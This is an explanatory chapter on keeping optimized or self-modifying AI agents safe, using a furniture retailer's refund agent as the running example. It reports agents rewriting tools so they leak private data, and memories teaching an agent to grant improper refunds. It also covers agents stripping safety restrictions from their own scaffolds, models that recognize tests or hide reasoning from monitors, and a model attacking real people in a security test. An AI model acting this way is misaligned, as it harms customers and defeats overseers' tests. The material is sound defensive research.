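The new scaffold looked harmless, but its Ensemble step, which picked one of three generated answers, tended to pick the most detailed. In one case, it picked an answer that contained the full communication between malware and its control server over one that only printed messages imitating it. A more complete answer is usually better on ordinary programming problems, so nothing steered the search away from this step.

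Suppose such a step always prefers a program to a refusal, so the scaffold refuses only when all three attempts refuse. If each attempt refuses independently with a probability of 36.3%, the scaffold's refusal rate falls to $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%.

The match may be partly luck. The tests used a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated attempts come out much alike, so the three answers should seldom disagree about refusing. Other changes, such as new prompts, may have caused part of the loss. The similarity between answers could also help explain why the repair did so little. Shao and colleagues told the Ensemble step to pay attention to safety, but it can't pick a safe answer if all three are harmful.

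The experiment shows that a scaffold search on harmless tasks can severely weaken refusals, but not how often this happens. It covers one model and one kind of task, and the agent already complied with more than half of the harmful requests under the original scaffold.

### Memories of past success

A scaffold can also change during use if the agent saves lessons from past tasks and adds them to later prompts. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software repairs three times and write down the strategies that helped. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of RedCode-Gen requests, down from 99.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

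They also simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This was a single simulation with few test requests, but the retailer's agent could easily learn the same lesson.

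In self-training, where models wrote their own coding problems and trained on the solutions, the share of safe replies fell more gradually, over 200 training steps. Testing every few weeks could catch that kind of decline early, but after a sudden collapse like the service agent's, it could leave customers with an unsafe agent for weeks. It is therefore better to test after each new memory, or at least to review memories before the agent uses them.

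The repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Additional safety training after self-training raised the share of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the starting level.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the loss comes from the content of the memories or from longer prompts alone. Their agents collected experience from harmless web tasks and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the memories with additional system instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success rates on BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks.

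| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content was clearly responsible. Zhao and colleagues found that the change went in the same direction in all seven models they tested, on web and household tasks, and that retrieving more memories per task made it worse. They argue that an agent learns from records of completed tasks how to act but not when to refuse. Distillation on harmless data is similar, since that data also contains no examples of refusing.

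An optimization step can raise an agent's attack success rate by making it more competent, without making it more willing to do harm. In 18% to 39% of the household cases where a memory turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one, the memory mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. The earlier outcomes were safe only because the agent had failed at the harmful task for technical reasons.

Adding memories of refusals kept the attack success rate down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A deployer who tries this fix therefore also has to measure over-refusal.

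### Linking a failure to a self-made change

It's hard to tell from a drop in an average score which change caused it. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants that started out identical. Only one assistant in each pair could rewrite its operating rules, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. After a series of ordinary tasks, the researchers froze that assistant and gave both the same safety tests.

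The assistants that could change themselves completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged assistants. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged assistants failed none.

The zero arises because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the changed assistant would fail and the unchanged one would not, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use. A fairer comparison covers all the task versions they tried during the search, where the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Even this comparison includes many tasks that the search had rewritten to provoke failures.

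In the 720 tests, changes to tools led to failures most often, in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for operating rules and 37% for memory. One assistant took a tool that removed private details by default and rewrote it to remove them only on request. Later tasks that didn't make the request exposed the details.

A language model judged whether each failure followed from an earlier self-made change. This links the failure to the process of self-modification but doesn't prove that a particular change caused it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that proving this would require two assistants that differ only in that change. With a tuned scaffold, an engineer can often make this comparison by restoring one old function and rerunning the failed test.

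A monitor that reads an assistant's reasoning before the assistant acts caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed rules or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, where an assistant can reason sensibly and still call a tool that leaks data.

### When the scaffold changes the test

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined how much the choice of scaffold affects safety scores when nobody has optimized the scaffold. Six models answered the same questions about bias, flattery, truthfulness and refusals, first directly and then through three hand-written scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers.

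One of the scaffolds let the model reason and use simple tools, and another added a second call that criticized the first answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent. The third scaffold, *map-reduce*, which splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate call and combines the results, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

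The test format seems to explain much of this result. Most questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. The separate calls then answered an open question, and a final call had to turn their answers into a choice. In another experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options, and the safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so these gaps don't mean the models had become more or less safe.

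The effects also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On questions that test for flattery, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer therefore can't assume that a scaffold is safe with one model because it worked well with another.

These small average effects are compatible with the large losses that Shao and colleagues found. Gringras tested fixed scaffolds, none of which picked the most detailed of several answers, and only 125 of the 2,617 questions called for a refusal. Given these results, a reviewer comparing two scaffolds should keep the questions, the answer format and the judge the same, and check that the new scaffold passes the whole question to the model.

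### Searching for accuracy, safety and low cost together

If a search on task success alone can damage safety, an obvious remedy is to include safety in the score. Mukherjee and Tanjim had their coding agent maximize

$$R(h) = \text{accuracy}(h) + \lambda_s\,\text{safety}(h) - \lambda_t\,\text{tokens}(h),$$

where $h$ is a scaffold. They set $\lambda_s = 1$, so a point of safety is worth a point of accuracy, and chose $\lambda_t$ so that saving 1,000 tokens is worth one point as well. The agent also sees the three measurements separately, along with logs of individual tasks. A new scaffold replaces the current best only if it has a higher $R$.

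The safety tests involve requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous or illegal for a particular user, such as buying tequila when the user has hepatitis. The safety score averages the share of unsafe requests that the system refuses and the share of harmless requests that it helps with, so a system that refuses everything scores 0.5.

MoMHa scored 0.781, compared with 0.569 for a similar system that optimized only accuracy. The gain came partly from a scaffold that processes the user's profile before the request. On the safety tasks, however, the accuracy-only system used a hand-written scaffold that no search had modified. The comparison therefore shows that a search can improve safety when safety is part of its goal, but not that searching for accuracy made the other system less safe.

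Mukherjee and Tanjim also removed parts of their method one at a time:

| Version of the search | Safety score | Accuracy on other tasks | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.781 | 0.539 | 572 |
| Agent sees only the total score, no logs | 0.754 | 0.539 | 640 |
| No goal for tokens | 0.748 | 0.512 | 641 |
| Accuracy first, then tokens | 0.735 | 0.520 | 667 |
| No written safety guidance for the agent | 0.716 | 0.528 | 620 |

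The full method has the highest safety score, but the differences are small for tests of this size. Each task had 50 examples for the search and 50 for the final test. All five versions scored 93% to 94% on one of the three safety tasks, so the differences come almost entirely from the 100 test examples in the other two. Twelve models answered each example, which averages out differences between models but not the effect of which examples happened to be in the test. That effect is too small to explain the 21-point gain over the accuracy-only system.

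A test of 50 examples is also far too small to check a strict limit on violations. A scaffold with no violations in 50 independent conversations could still have a true violation rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The search also writes a separate scaffold for each task, so the 0.781 describes the scaffolds written for the safety tasks and doesn't measure how readily the programming scaffold would refuse.

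The larger problem for the retailer is that $R$ is a penalty with fixed weights and sets no limit on harm. Suppose the call that checks refunds uses 1,000 tokens, and removing it would raise the violation rate from 0.5% to 1.4%. If the safety score is the share of conversations without a violation, removing the check loses 0.9 points for safety and gains one point for the tokens saved, so the search removes it and the agent exceeds its 1% limit. A threshold on the violation rate would reject that scaffold however many tokens it saved.

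Yu and colleagues avoid a single fixed weighting by keeping several scaffolds, each with different priorities. For each set of weights, the search tries to improve whichever goal has the largest weighted shortfall from the best value seen so far. It does this by minimizing

$$\max_j \; \lambda_j\,\big|z_j^* - f_j(h)\big|.$$

Here $f_j(h)$ is the scaffold's score on goal $j$ and $z_j^*$ is the best score so far. Scoring scaffolds this way makes it harder for a large gain on one goal to offset a loss on another. Yu and colleagues prefer this method to a safety threshold because it maps out the possible trade-offs. But they finally choose the scaffold whose weaker score is highest, and that score could still be too low for approval. An engineer would first have to discard the scaffolds that miss the limit.

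Their work also gives some reason for optimism. On tests that ask for code that both works and resists attacks, better scaffolds often improved both qualities. If 80% of programs work and 80% are secure, the share that are both working and secure can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, so Yu and colleagues also report that combined share.

### Rules that code can check

A scaffold is a program, so software can check some of its properties before anything runs. Scaffolds are therefore the best place for structural rules, the form of invariant closest to ordinary software.

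Mukherjee and Tanjim check every new scaffold this way. Their checker parses the Python code and rejects it if it imports modules that give access to files, other programs or the network. It also rejects code that calls functions such as `exec`, which runs text as code. Scaffolds that pass run in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment, with at most 200 model calls and 100,000 tokens.

All five versions of the search scored 1.00 on these code checks because the checker had rejected every scaffold that would have scored less. Their safety scores on users' requests still ranged from 0.716 to 0.781. A list of forbidden operations blocks only what is on it, and Mukherjee and Tanjim had to allow `eval`, which can also run code, for math tasks. The sandbox is there partly to contain what the list misses.

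*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves that an agent obeys a rule on every valid input. A planner model writes the agent's program, and each language model call in it goes through a wrapper. Like DSPy's Assert, the wrapper checks the output against a rule and retries if it fails. But after a set number of failures, it returns the output of a simple fallback program that a verifier has already proved to obey the rule.

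The verifier then proves that the whole program obeys the user's rules, using only what the wrappers guarantee:

$$\forall x:\; \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x)).$$

$\Phi$ describes valid inputs, $\Psi$ describes the rule, and $f$ is the agent. The proof assumes nothing about the model's weights, so it still holds after fine-tuning and should also hold after quantization or distillation. The search can then optimize task success among the programs that pass.

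In simulated airline customer service, the rules included who qualifies for a refund and whether the agent has verified the customer's identity. An agent built on Qwen3-8B completed 52.6% of the tasks without breaking any of these rules. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier results in which unconstrained agents broke such policies in 68% to 76% of interactions. The guarantee holds only if people correctly write the rules and the code that checks them. An agent can also obey every rule by always using its fallback, so ordinary tests of its usefulness are still needed.

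These rules hold only if the tuner cannot edit the code that enforces them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its own scaffold, and recommends keeping the safeguards outside it. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) similarly lets agents that write mathematical proofs rewrite their own workflow, but not the code that verifies proofs and assigns rewards.

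Rules can also govern the editing itself. *EvoUndo* (2026) examines whether a change to a scaffold can be reversed, so that the agent returns to its earlier state. Reversibility doesn't prevent a harmful change, but it lets the operator undo one.

### A refund limit that survives every rewrite

Suppose the retailer moves its refund limit into a payment service on a separate machine. Only this service has access to the company's bank account, and the tuner can't edit it. Every version of the agent has to call the same function to pay a refund:

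```python
def pay_refund(order, amount, approval=None):
    if amount <= 0:
        return "invalid amount"
    with lock(order):
        total = refunded_so_far(order) + amount
        if total > 200 and not approved(approval, order, total):
            return "needs approval"
        send_and_record_payment(order, amount)
        return "paid"
```

The function `approved` checks for a record that only an employee's login can create. Refunds on an order never total more than $200 unless an employee has approved that total. This invariant holds at the start, when nothing has been refunded. Each payment goes out only if the new total is within the limit or has approval, so the invariant still holds afterward, regardless of what code calls the refund function or which model wrote the request.

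Because the tuner may reorganize the agent, the function checks the total for the order and locks the order while it works. An agent could otherwise pay $150 twice. Without the lock, a scaffold that runs three attempts at once could pay three refunds before any of them appeared in the records, even with the check on the total.

The refusal rate has no such protection. Suppose the model refuses 90% of requests for help with a false damage claim, and the tuner rewrites the scaffold three times. If the attempts are independent and the scaffold always prefers a helpful answer to a refusal, the results are:

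| Scaffold | Requests for help with fraud refused | Refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | Holds |
| Best of three attempts | $0.9^3$ = 73% | Holds |
| Best of five attempts | $0.9^5$ = 59% | Holds |
| Best of five, with memories that lower refusals to 80% per attempt | $0.8^5$ = 33% | Holds |

The retailer can protect customers' data in a similar way, by having the order database return only the logged-in customer's orders. The agent then can't reveal another customer's address from the database, because it never receives that address. But no simple check can recognize every reply that helps with fraud, and the payment service will pay a false claim for $180. The retailer therefore has to test whether the agent helps with fraud after each rewrite.

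Refunds blocked by the payment service can still be a useful warning. If the service blocks 30 refunds per 1,000 conversations after a rewrite, up from 2 before it, the limit has held, but the new agent is much worse at following its instructions.

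## Regression test suites: checking every candidate

After each rewrite, the retailer can rerun a *regression suite* to check whether its agent still refuses to help with fraud. The suite is a fixed set of tests with a passing standard chosen in advance, and engineers don't release a candidate that falls short of it.

A regression suite checks whether one exact version of a system has lost behavior that an earlier version had. A benchmark may contain the same kinds of tests, but people mostly use it to rank models by an average score, where better results on one topic can hide worse results on another.

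A regression suite also differs from a constraint because it rejects candidates without steering the search. Engineers can therefore use it with any optimizer, even one they can't change, such as a hosting company's quantizer. The drawback is that an optimizer with no information about safety may waste work by producing 100 candidates that all fail. Engineers can avoid this by feeding the test results back to the optimizer, but then the suite becomes part of the search and passing it is weaker evidence of safety.

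### What to put in a suite

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends separate tests for six kinds of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security leaks, bias, behavior that shifts after an update, and deliberate misuse. In one of Zhou's examples, an assistant that explains how to configure clinical trial software should decline to recommend a treatment, even a correct one. A general safety benchmark wouldn't test this, because the rule is specific to one product.

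For the furniture retailer, a suite might include these tests:

| Kind of test | Example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures | The ten conversations that broke a rule in the first review | A known problem getting worse |
| Harmful and harmless pairs | Help with a false damage claim, and with a true one | Lost refusals; over-refusal |
| Open-ended questions | A letter to a customer who is behind on payments | Stereotypes, which multiple-choice tests can miss |
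| Other languages | The same fraud request in Spanish and Korean | Losses that an English test doesn't show |
| Full agent runs | A customer who asks for $150 back, twice | Wrong actions, such as a second payment |

Some of these cases are hand-picked, and others should be a random sample of real conversations. Hand-picked cases are good for finding specific failures, but estimating how often the agent breaks a rule in use requires the random sample.

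Test suites usually grow over time. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a suite for a marketing assistant that went from 59 to 133 tests in four weeks. The team added cases from its own use of the assistant, from rejected builds and from attacks it had thought up. The success rate fell as the suite grew, which Maiorano attributes to harder tests. That is plausible, but the rate would also have fallen if the assistant had got worse. Reporting results on the original 59 tests separately would help distinguish these explanations, so a growing suite should keep a fixed core of tests.

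### What zero failures can show

Suppose the retailer tests an agent on 300 randomly sampled conversations and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 4.9% for $p = 1\%$ and lower for higher rates. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

Zero failures in $n$ tests supports a failure rate below roughly $3/n$. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests, and below one in a million takes about three million. Sampling can't establish that a very rare harm is rare enough, which is a reason to enforce the most serious rules in code.

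Requiring zero failures also rejects many acceptable agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the retailer's limit, would pass all 300 tests only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows some failures would reject fewer acceptable agents. The same agent would meet the earlier limit of 12 violations in 2,000 conversations about 79% of the time.

### Comparing two versions on the same conversations

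A reviewer often wants to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. It helps to give both versions the same conversations and sort the results into pairs. In this invented example, the old agent breaks a rule in ten of 2,000 conversations and the new one in 20:

| | New agent passes | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent passes** | 1,975 | 15 |
| **Old agent fails** | 5 | 5 |

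*McNemar's test* excludes the 1,980 conversations in which both agents got the same result. If the change had no effect, each of the other 20 would be as likely to favor one agent as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then be about 4%, so the new agent is probably worse. A standard test that treats the results as two separate samples, with 10 failures in one and 20 in the other, gives about 7%. Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between conversations.

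The test also works when the agents' replies are partly random. If the agents' behavior hasn't really changed, randomness should flip about as many cases from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two versions are equally safe. Suppose a reviewer tests only 100 conversations, and the old agent passes them all while the new one fails three. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven would occur 25% of the time if the two were equally safe, so the reviewer reports no significant difference. But the new agent's true violation rate could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence. If release requires only "no significant difference", a team can pass more easily by running fewer tests.

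### The equivalence margin

To show that two versions are close enough, a reviewer first sets an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they will treat as negligible. The new version passes only if the data rule out a larger difference. If only a change for the worse matters, the reviewer uses a *noninferiority test*, which checks only that the new version is not worse by more than the margin.

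Let $b$ be the number of cases that newly fail, $c$ the number that newly pass and $n$ the total. At 95% confidence, the rise in the failure rate is at most about

$$\frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

With $b = 15$, $c = 5$ and $n = 2{,}000$, this is 0.87 percentage points, so the new agent passes if the margin is set at one point, even though McNemar's test found it significantly worse. Both results can be right because the agent is probably worse, but by less than a point.

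But a one-point margin is too large here, because it would let a violation rate of 0.5% triple. The reviewer should reject the new agent anyway, since its 20 violations exceed the 12 that the 1% limit allows. A margin of one or two points may be fine for a refusal rate near 90%, but rare violations need a much smaller one. The reviewer should set the margin before seeing the results, as Gringras did in the scaffold study, and keep in mind that each new release can worsen by the full margin again.

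### Testing many candidates

An optimizer may produce dozens of candidates. If each has a true violation rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of passing the zero-failure test with 300 cases. Among 100 such candidates, tested on separate fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{100} \approx 99.3\%.$$

The passing candidates can then be a poor selection. Suppose 95 of the 100 have a 1% violation rate and the other five never break a rule. On average, between four and five of the 95 will pass by luck, along with the five good ones, so nearly half of the passing candidates are no safer than those that failed. If breaking rules helps to close conversations, the optimizer will rank the lucky candidates above the good ones.

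As with the 20 prompts earlier, the team can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. Each one then needs enough tests that a candidate with a 1% violation rate would pass only 0.05% of the time:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0005}{\ln 0.99}, \quad \text{or 757 tests.}$$

This is only about two and a half times as many tests per candidate, but 100 candidates would need 75,700 tests in total. Maiorano's suite took about six more seconds for each added test, so testing the candidates one after another would take more than five days.

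A team can use fewer resources by choosing a winner on development cases and then testing only that candidate on 300 fresh ones. The optimizer never used the fresh cases, so its choices can't have adapted to them and no correction is necessary. If the winner fails, the team needs another fresh set.

### How often a team can reuse its tests

Fresh cases are expensive because people have to collect and label them. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how large a test set must be for a team to reuse it safely. Their system accepts release rules about three quantities: the accuracy of the new model, $n$, the accuracy of the old one, $o$, and the share of predictions that changed, $d$. For example, a team can write

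```text
n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01
```

to require a gain of two percentage points, measured to within one point. If the measurement is too uncertain to settle the matter, a setting chosen in advance determines whether the model passes. For a safety rule, an uncertain candidate should fail.

The number of test cases depends on how much the developers learn from each result. The following figures are for measuring one quantity, such as accuracy, to within one point with 99.99% reliability:

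| Use of the test set | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One model | About 46,000 |
| 32 models, with results hidden from the developers | 63,381 |
| 32 models, with "pass" or "fail" reported after each | 156,956 |

The last number is higher because developers can respond to each result. Thirty-two pass-or-fail results can form $2^{32}$ different histories, and each history could lead to a different next model, so the calculation divides the permitted error by $2^{32}$. The number of cases doesn't become absurdly large because it grows only with the logarithm of $2^{32}$.

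Renggli and colleagues also found a compromise in which developers learn whether each model failed, but the team retires the test set as soon as one passes. While the set is in use, developers can have seen only failures, so the team needs no more test cases than if it had hidden the results. After retiring the set, the team can give it to the developers for their own experiments.

The same reasoning applies to the retailer's zero-failure test. If a prompt compiler tries up to 100 prompts on one test set, receives only the word "fail" and stops at the first one that passes, 757 cases are enough. If it continues after a pass, the same method requires about 7,200 cases. Neither number applies to an optimizer like GEPA if it can read the failed conversations, which give it far more information than a single word.

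When two versions agree on most cases, people need to label only the cases where the versions differ. Renggli and colleagues calculate that if at most 10% of predictions change, a team could check a new model each day with 2,188 new labels, or about three hours of work at five seconds per label. This method suits classifiers better than chatbots, because two versions of a chatbot almost never write identical replies. A team testing a chatbot could have an automated judge label every reply and then check by hand the cases where the two versions get different labels, but this would miss errors that the judge makes on both versions.

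In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, another way to limit what developers learn from hidden data. A program compares a model's scores on the development data and the hidden data. If the scores are close, it reports only the development score. If they differ, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts from a budget. Developers can run many checks this way as long as they seldom overfit. But a team checking a 1% limit needs noise well below one percentage point, which requires a large hidden set. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) presents another system to manage overfitting during continuous development.

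### Release gates in practice

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) builds a release gate around negative flips, the cases that passed before a change and fail after it. In each round, a coding agent studies the current agent's failures and proposes one new version. The gate then compares the two versions case by case. On a tool-use benchmark, it rejected one candidate that fixed 42 cases and broke 28. A rule based on the average score would have accepted that candidate because it passed 14 more cases overall. The accepted versions each broke two to five cases.

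Zhang also ran the process without the gate on a benchmark of web tasks. The negative flip rate rose from 3.1% to 14.8%, and four releases broke more cases than a preset limit allowed, whereas none did with the gate. The gate only slightly reduced the share of new tasks the final agent solved, from 35.0% to 34.2%.

However, these flips come from the same tasks that the coding agent used for development. The gated agent passed 78.5% of those tasks but only 34.2% of new ones, so a low flip rate on familiar tasks may not carry over to others. The tests also measured task success, not safety.

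Engineers could run fewer tests if they could predict which cases a change will break, but for now they have to run the whole suite. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of these failures in updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while the change in its answer's probability between versions was often more useful for code. No sign worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely helped. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

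Deployers may also need to test even when they have changed nothing themselves. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out that a provider can alter a hosted model without renaming it. They propose that deployers write a contract for each kind of risk and block updates that violate it. In one example, at least 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may contain a security violation.

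Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial of their own, testing 25 prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. One model wrote a database function that passed every test, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. They suspect an unannounced change, but chance is also possible, since some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. They set their thresholds by intuition. Even under a rule of zero security violations, a system with a true violation rate of 7% could pass if a deployer checks 40 independent replies.

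Maiorano's four-week study shows how a gate can include a safety check without testing safety rigorously. The gate checked 38 builds on task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and citation of sources. It rejected the first two because half of the answers that needed a source had none, and approved the other 36. Removing the safety check would not have changed any decision.

The safety score never fell below its 95% threshold, and it was identical in all runs with the same number of tests. For example, it was 97% in all nine runs with 59 tests and 96% in all eight runs with 106. Either none of the releases affected safety, or the tests were too coarse to detect a change. One way to find out whether the suite can detect a drop in safety is to weaken a build deliberately, for instance by deleting a safety rule from its prompt.

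### Judges that make mistakes

A judge's false alarms and its missed violations cause different problems. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 200, a perfectly safe agent passes a 300-case test that allows no failures only 22% of the time. A person can easily fix this by reading the few replies the judge flagged.

Missed violations are harder to find, because they are among the many replies that passed. Testers can add replies with known violations and count how many the judge catches. If it catches 80%, a true violation rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the zero-failure test needs 373 cases instead of about 300. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly checked an automated monitor for cheating in its tests against cheating that people had identified, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

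The judge should also be independent of the system it scores. When Zhang gave the model that assessed failures access to the agent's prompts and code, the negative flip rate rose from 3.1% to 6.7%.

### Random replies and repeated prompts

A single run can miss a violation that the agent commits only sometimes, so testers often repeat each prompt. But repeating prompts doesn't replace testing more of them. Suppose one prompt in 100 always triggers a violation and the others never do. A test with 300 different prompts misses the problem 4.9% of the time. Running 60 prompts five times each also produces 300 replies, but misses it 55% of the time.

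It is therefore better to spend the random sample's budget on new conversations and to save repeated runs for severe past failures, such as giving out a customer's address.

### Harms that nobody listed

A regression test suite can detect a harm only if some test provokes it and the judge has a rule against it. For example, adding more refund tests would not reveal that the retailer's new agent gives out store credit instead of refunds.

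Several practices narrow this gap without closing it. People can try to break each new version without following a script, and the retailer can turn complaints and incidents into new tests. A reviewer can read a random sample of conversations that passed and look for anything undesirable, without a checklist. It helps to focus on conversations in which the new agent used different tools or spent more money than the old one. If the agent gives out store credit, a problem might show up in the accounts before it shows up in any safety score.

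### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as with customers. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of test conversations as tests and follows every rule in those. In the other 10%, and with all real customers, it breaks a rule 5% of the time. The measured violation rate would then be 0.5%, the rate the retailer's reviewer found acceptable.

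A model's ability to recognize tests is called *evaluation awareness*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this suspicion improves or worsens the model's behavior, or by how much. The 43% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the model's behavior in tests differs from its ordinary behavior.

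Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before release and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The report adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

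A failed test is strong evidence of a problem even when the model suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which a model attacked real people during a security test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A pass is weaker evidence, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

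Testers can measure part of the effect by running the same conversations with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented names or a customer who asks for something harmful in the first message. McNemar's test then shows whether violations increase when the signs are gone. This is worth doing for both the old and the new version, because optimization might change how well a model recognizes tests. If it does, comparing the versions could show a gain or loss in safety that customers would never experience.

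The retailer can also replay recorded conversations instead of invented ones and, after release, score a random sample of new customer conversations. If the violation rate in that sample is well above the rate in the suite, the retailer should withdraw the new version and find out how the tests differ from real use.

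## Re-certification: renewing the safety argument after the change

A candidate that passes its regression suite has met one standard on one set of cases. Somebody still has to decide whether to let it serve customers. This decision is called *certification*. A reviewer or public authority examines the evidence for the system's safety and approves it. The approval covers one version of the system, for one use and a limited period.

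The retailer's old agent broke a rule in ten of 2,000 conversations. That result will stay true, but the approval based on it can lapse when the agent, its customers or the known attacks change. For the same reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment.

*Re-certification*, the new decision after a change, doesn't always mean repeating all the work, because some of the old evidence may still apply.

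### A safety case for the retailer's agent

To find out which evidence still applies, a reviewer needs a record of what each piece was meant to show. A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, provides this record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two.

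Suppose the retailer's main claim is that the agent is safe enough to handle orders and refunds for the next year. The table lists supporting claims and how each optimization step affects them.

| Claim | Evidence | Distillation | Quantization | Prompt compilation | Scaffold tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of conversations break a rule | Ten violations in 2,000 conversations | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
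| The agent refuses to help with fraud | Tests with fraud requests | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| No refund above $200 goes out without approval | A second model call checks every refund | In doubt | In doubt | Holds | Lost |
| The agent can't look up another customer's order | The database returns only the logged-in customer's orders | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The judge catches most violations | Replies with known violations | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt |
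| The test conversations resemble real ones | A random sample of recent traffic | Holds | Holds | In doubt | Holds |

The refund claim is in doubt after distillation and quantization because the second call may use the new, weaker model. It holds after prompt compilation only if the compiler didn't change the second call's own instructions. The claim about the judge is in doubt because a new model or prompt may change how the agent words its replies. If the compiled prompt keeps difficult conversations from reaching human staff, the agent will also face cases that the old sample didn't contain.

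Every step undermines the claims that rest on measurements of the model's behavior. The claim about customers' orders still holds after all four steps, as long as no optimizer can edit the database's access rules. If the retailer moves its refund limit into a separate payment service, the refund claim will still hold too. Enforcing rules in code outside the model therefore also reduces the work of every later re-certification.

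### Certificates that a compressed network can inherit

For some image classifiers, there is a mathematical way to carry evidence over to a changed network. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If at least a share $p_A$ of the copies get that label, and $p_A$ is above one half, the answer provably stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

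$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p_A = 0.90$, $R$ is 1.28. (The size of a change is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, each treated as a list of numbers.)

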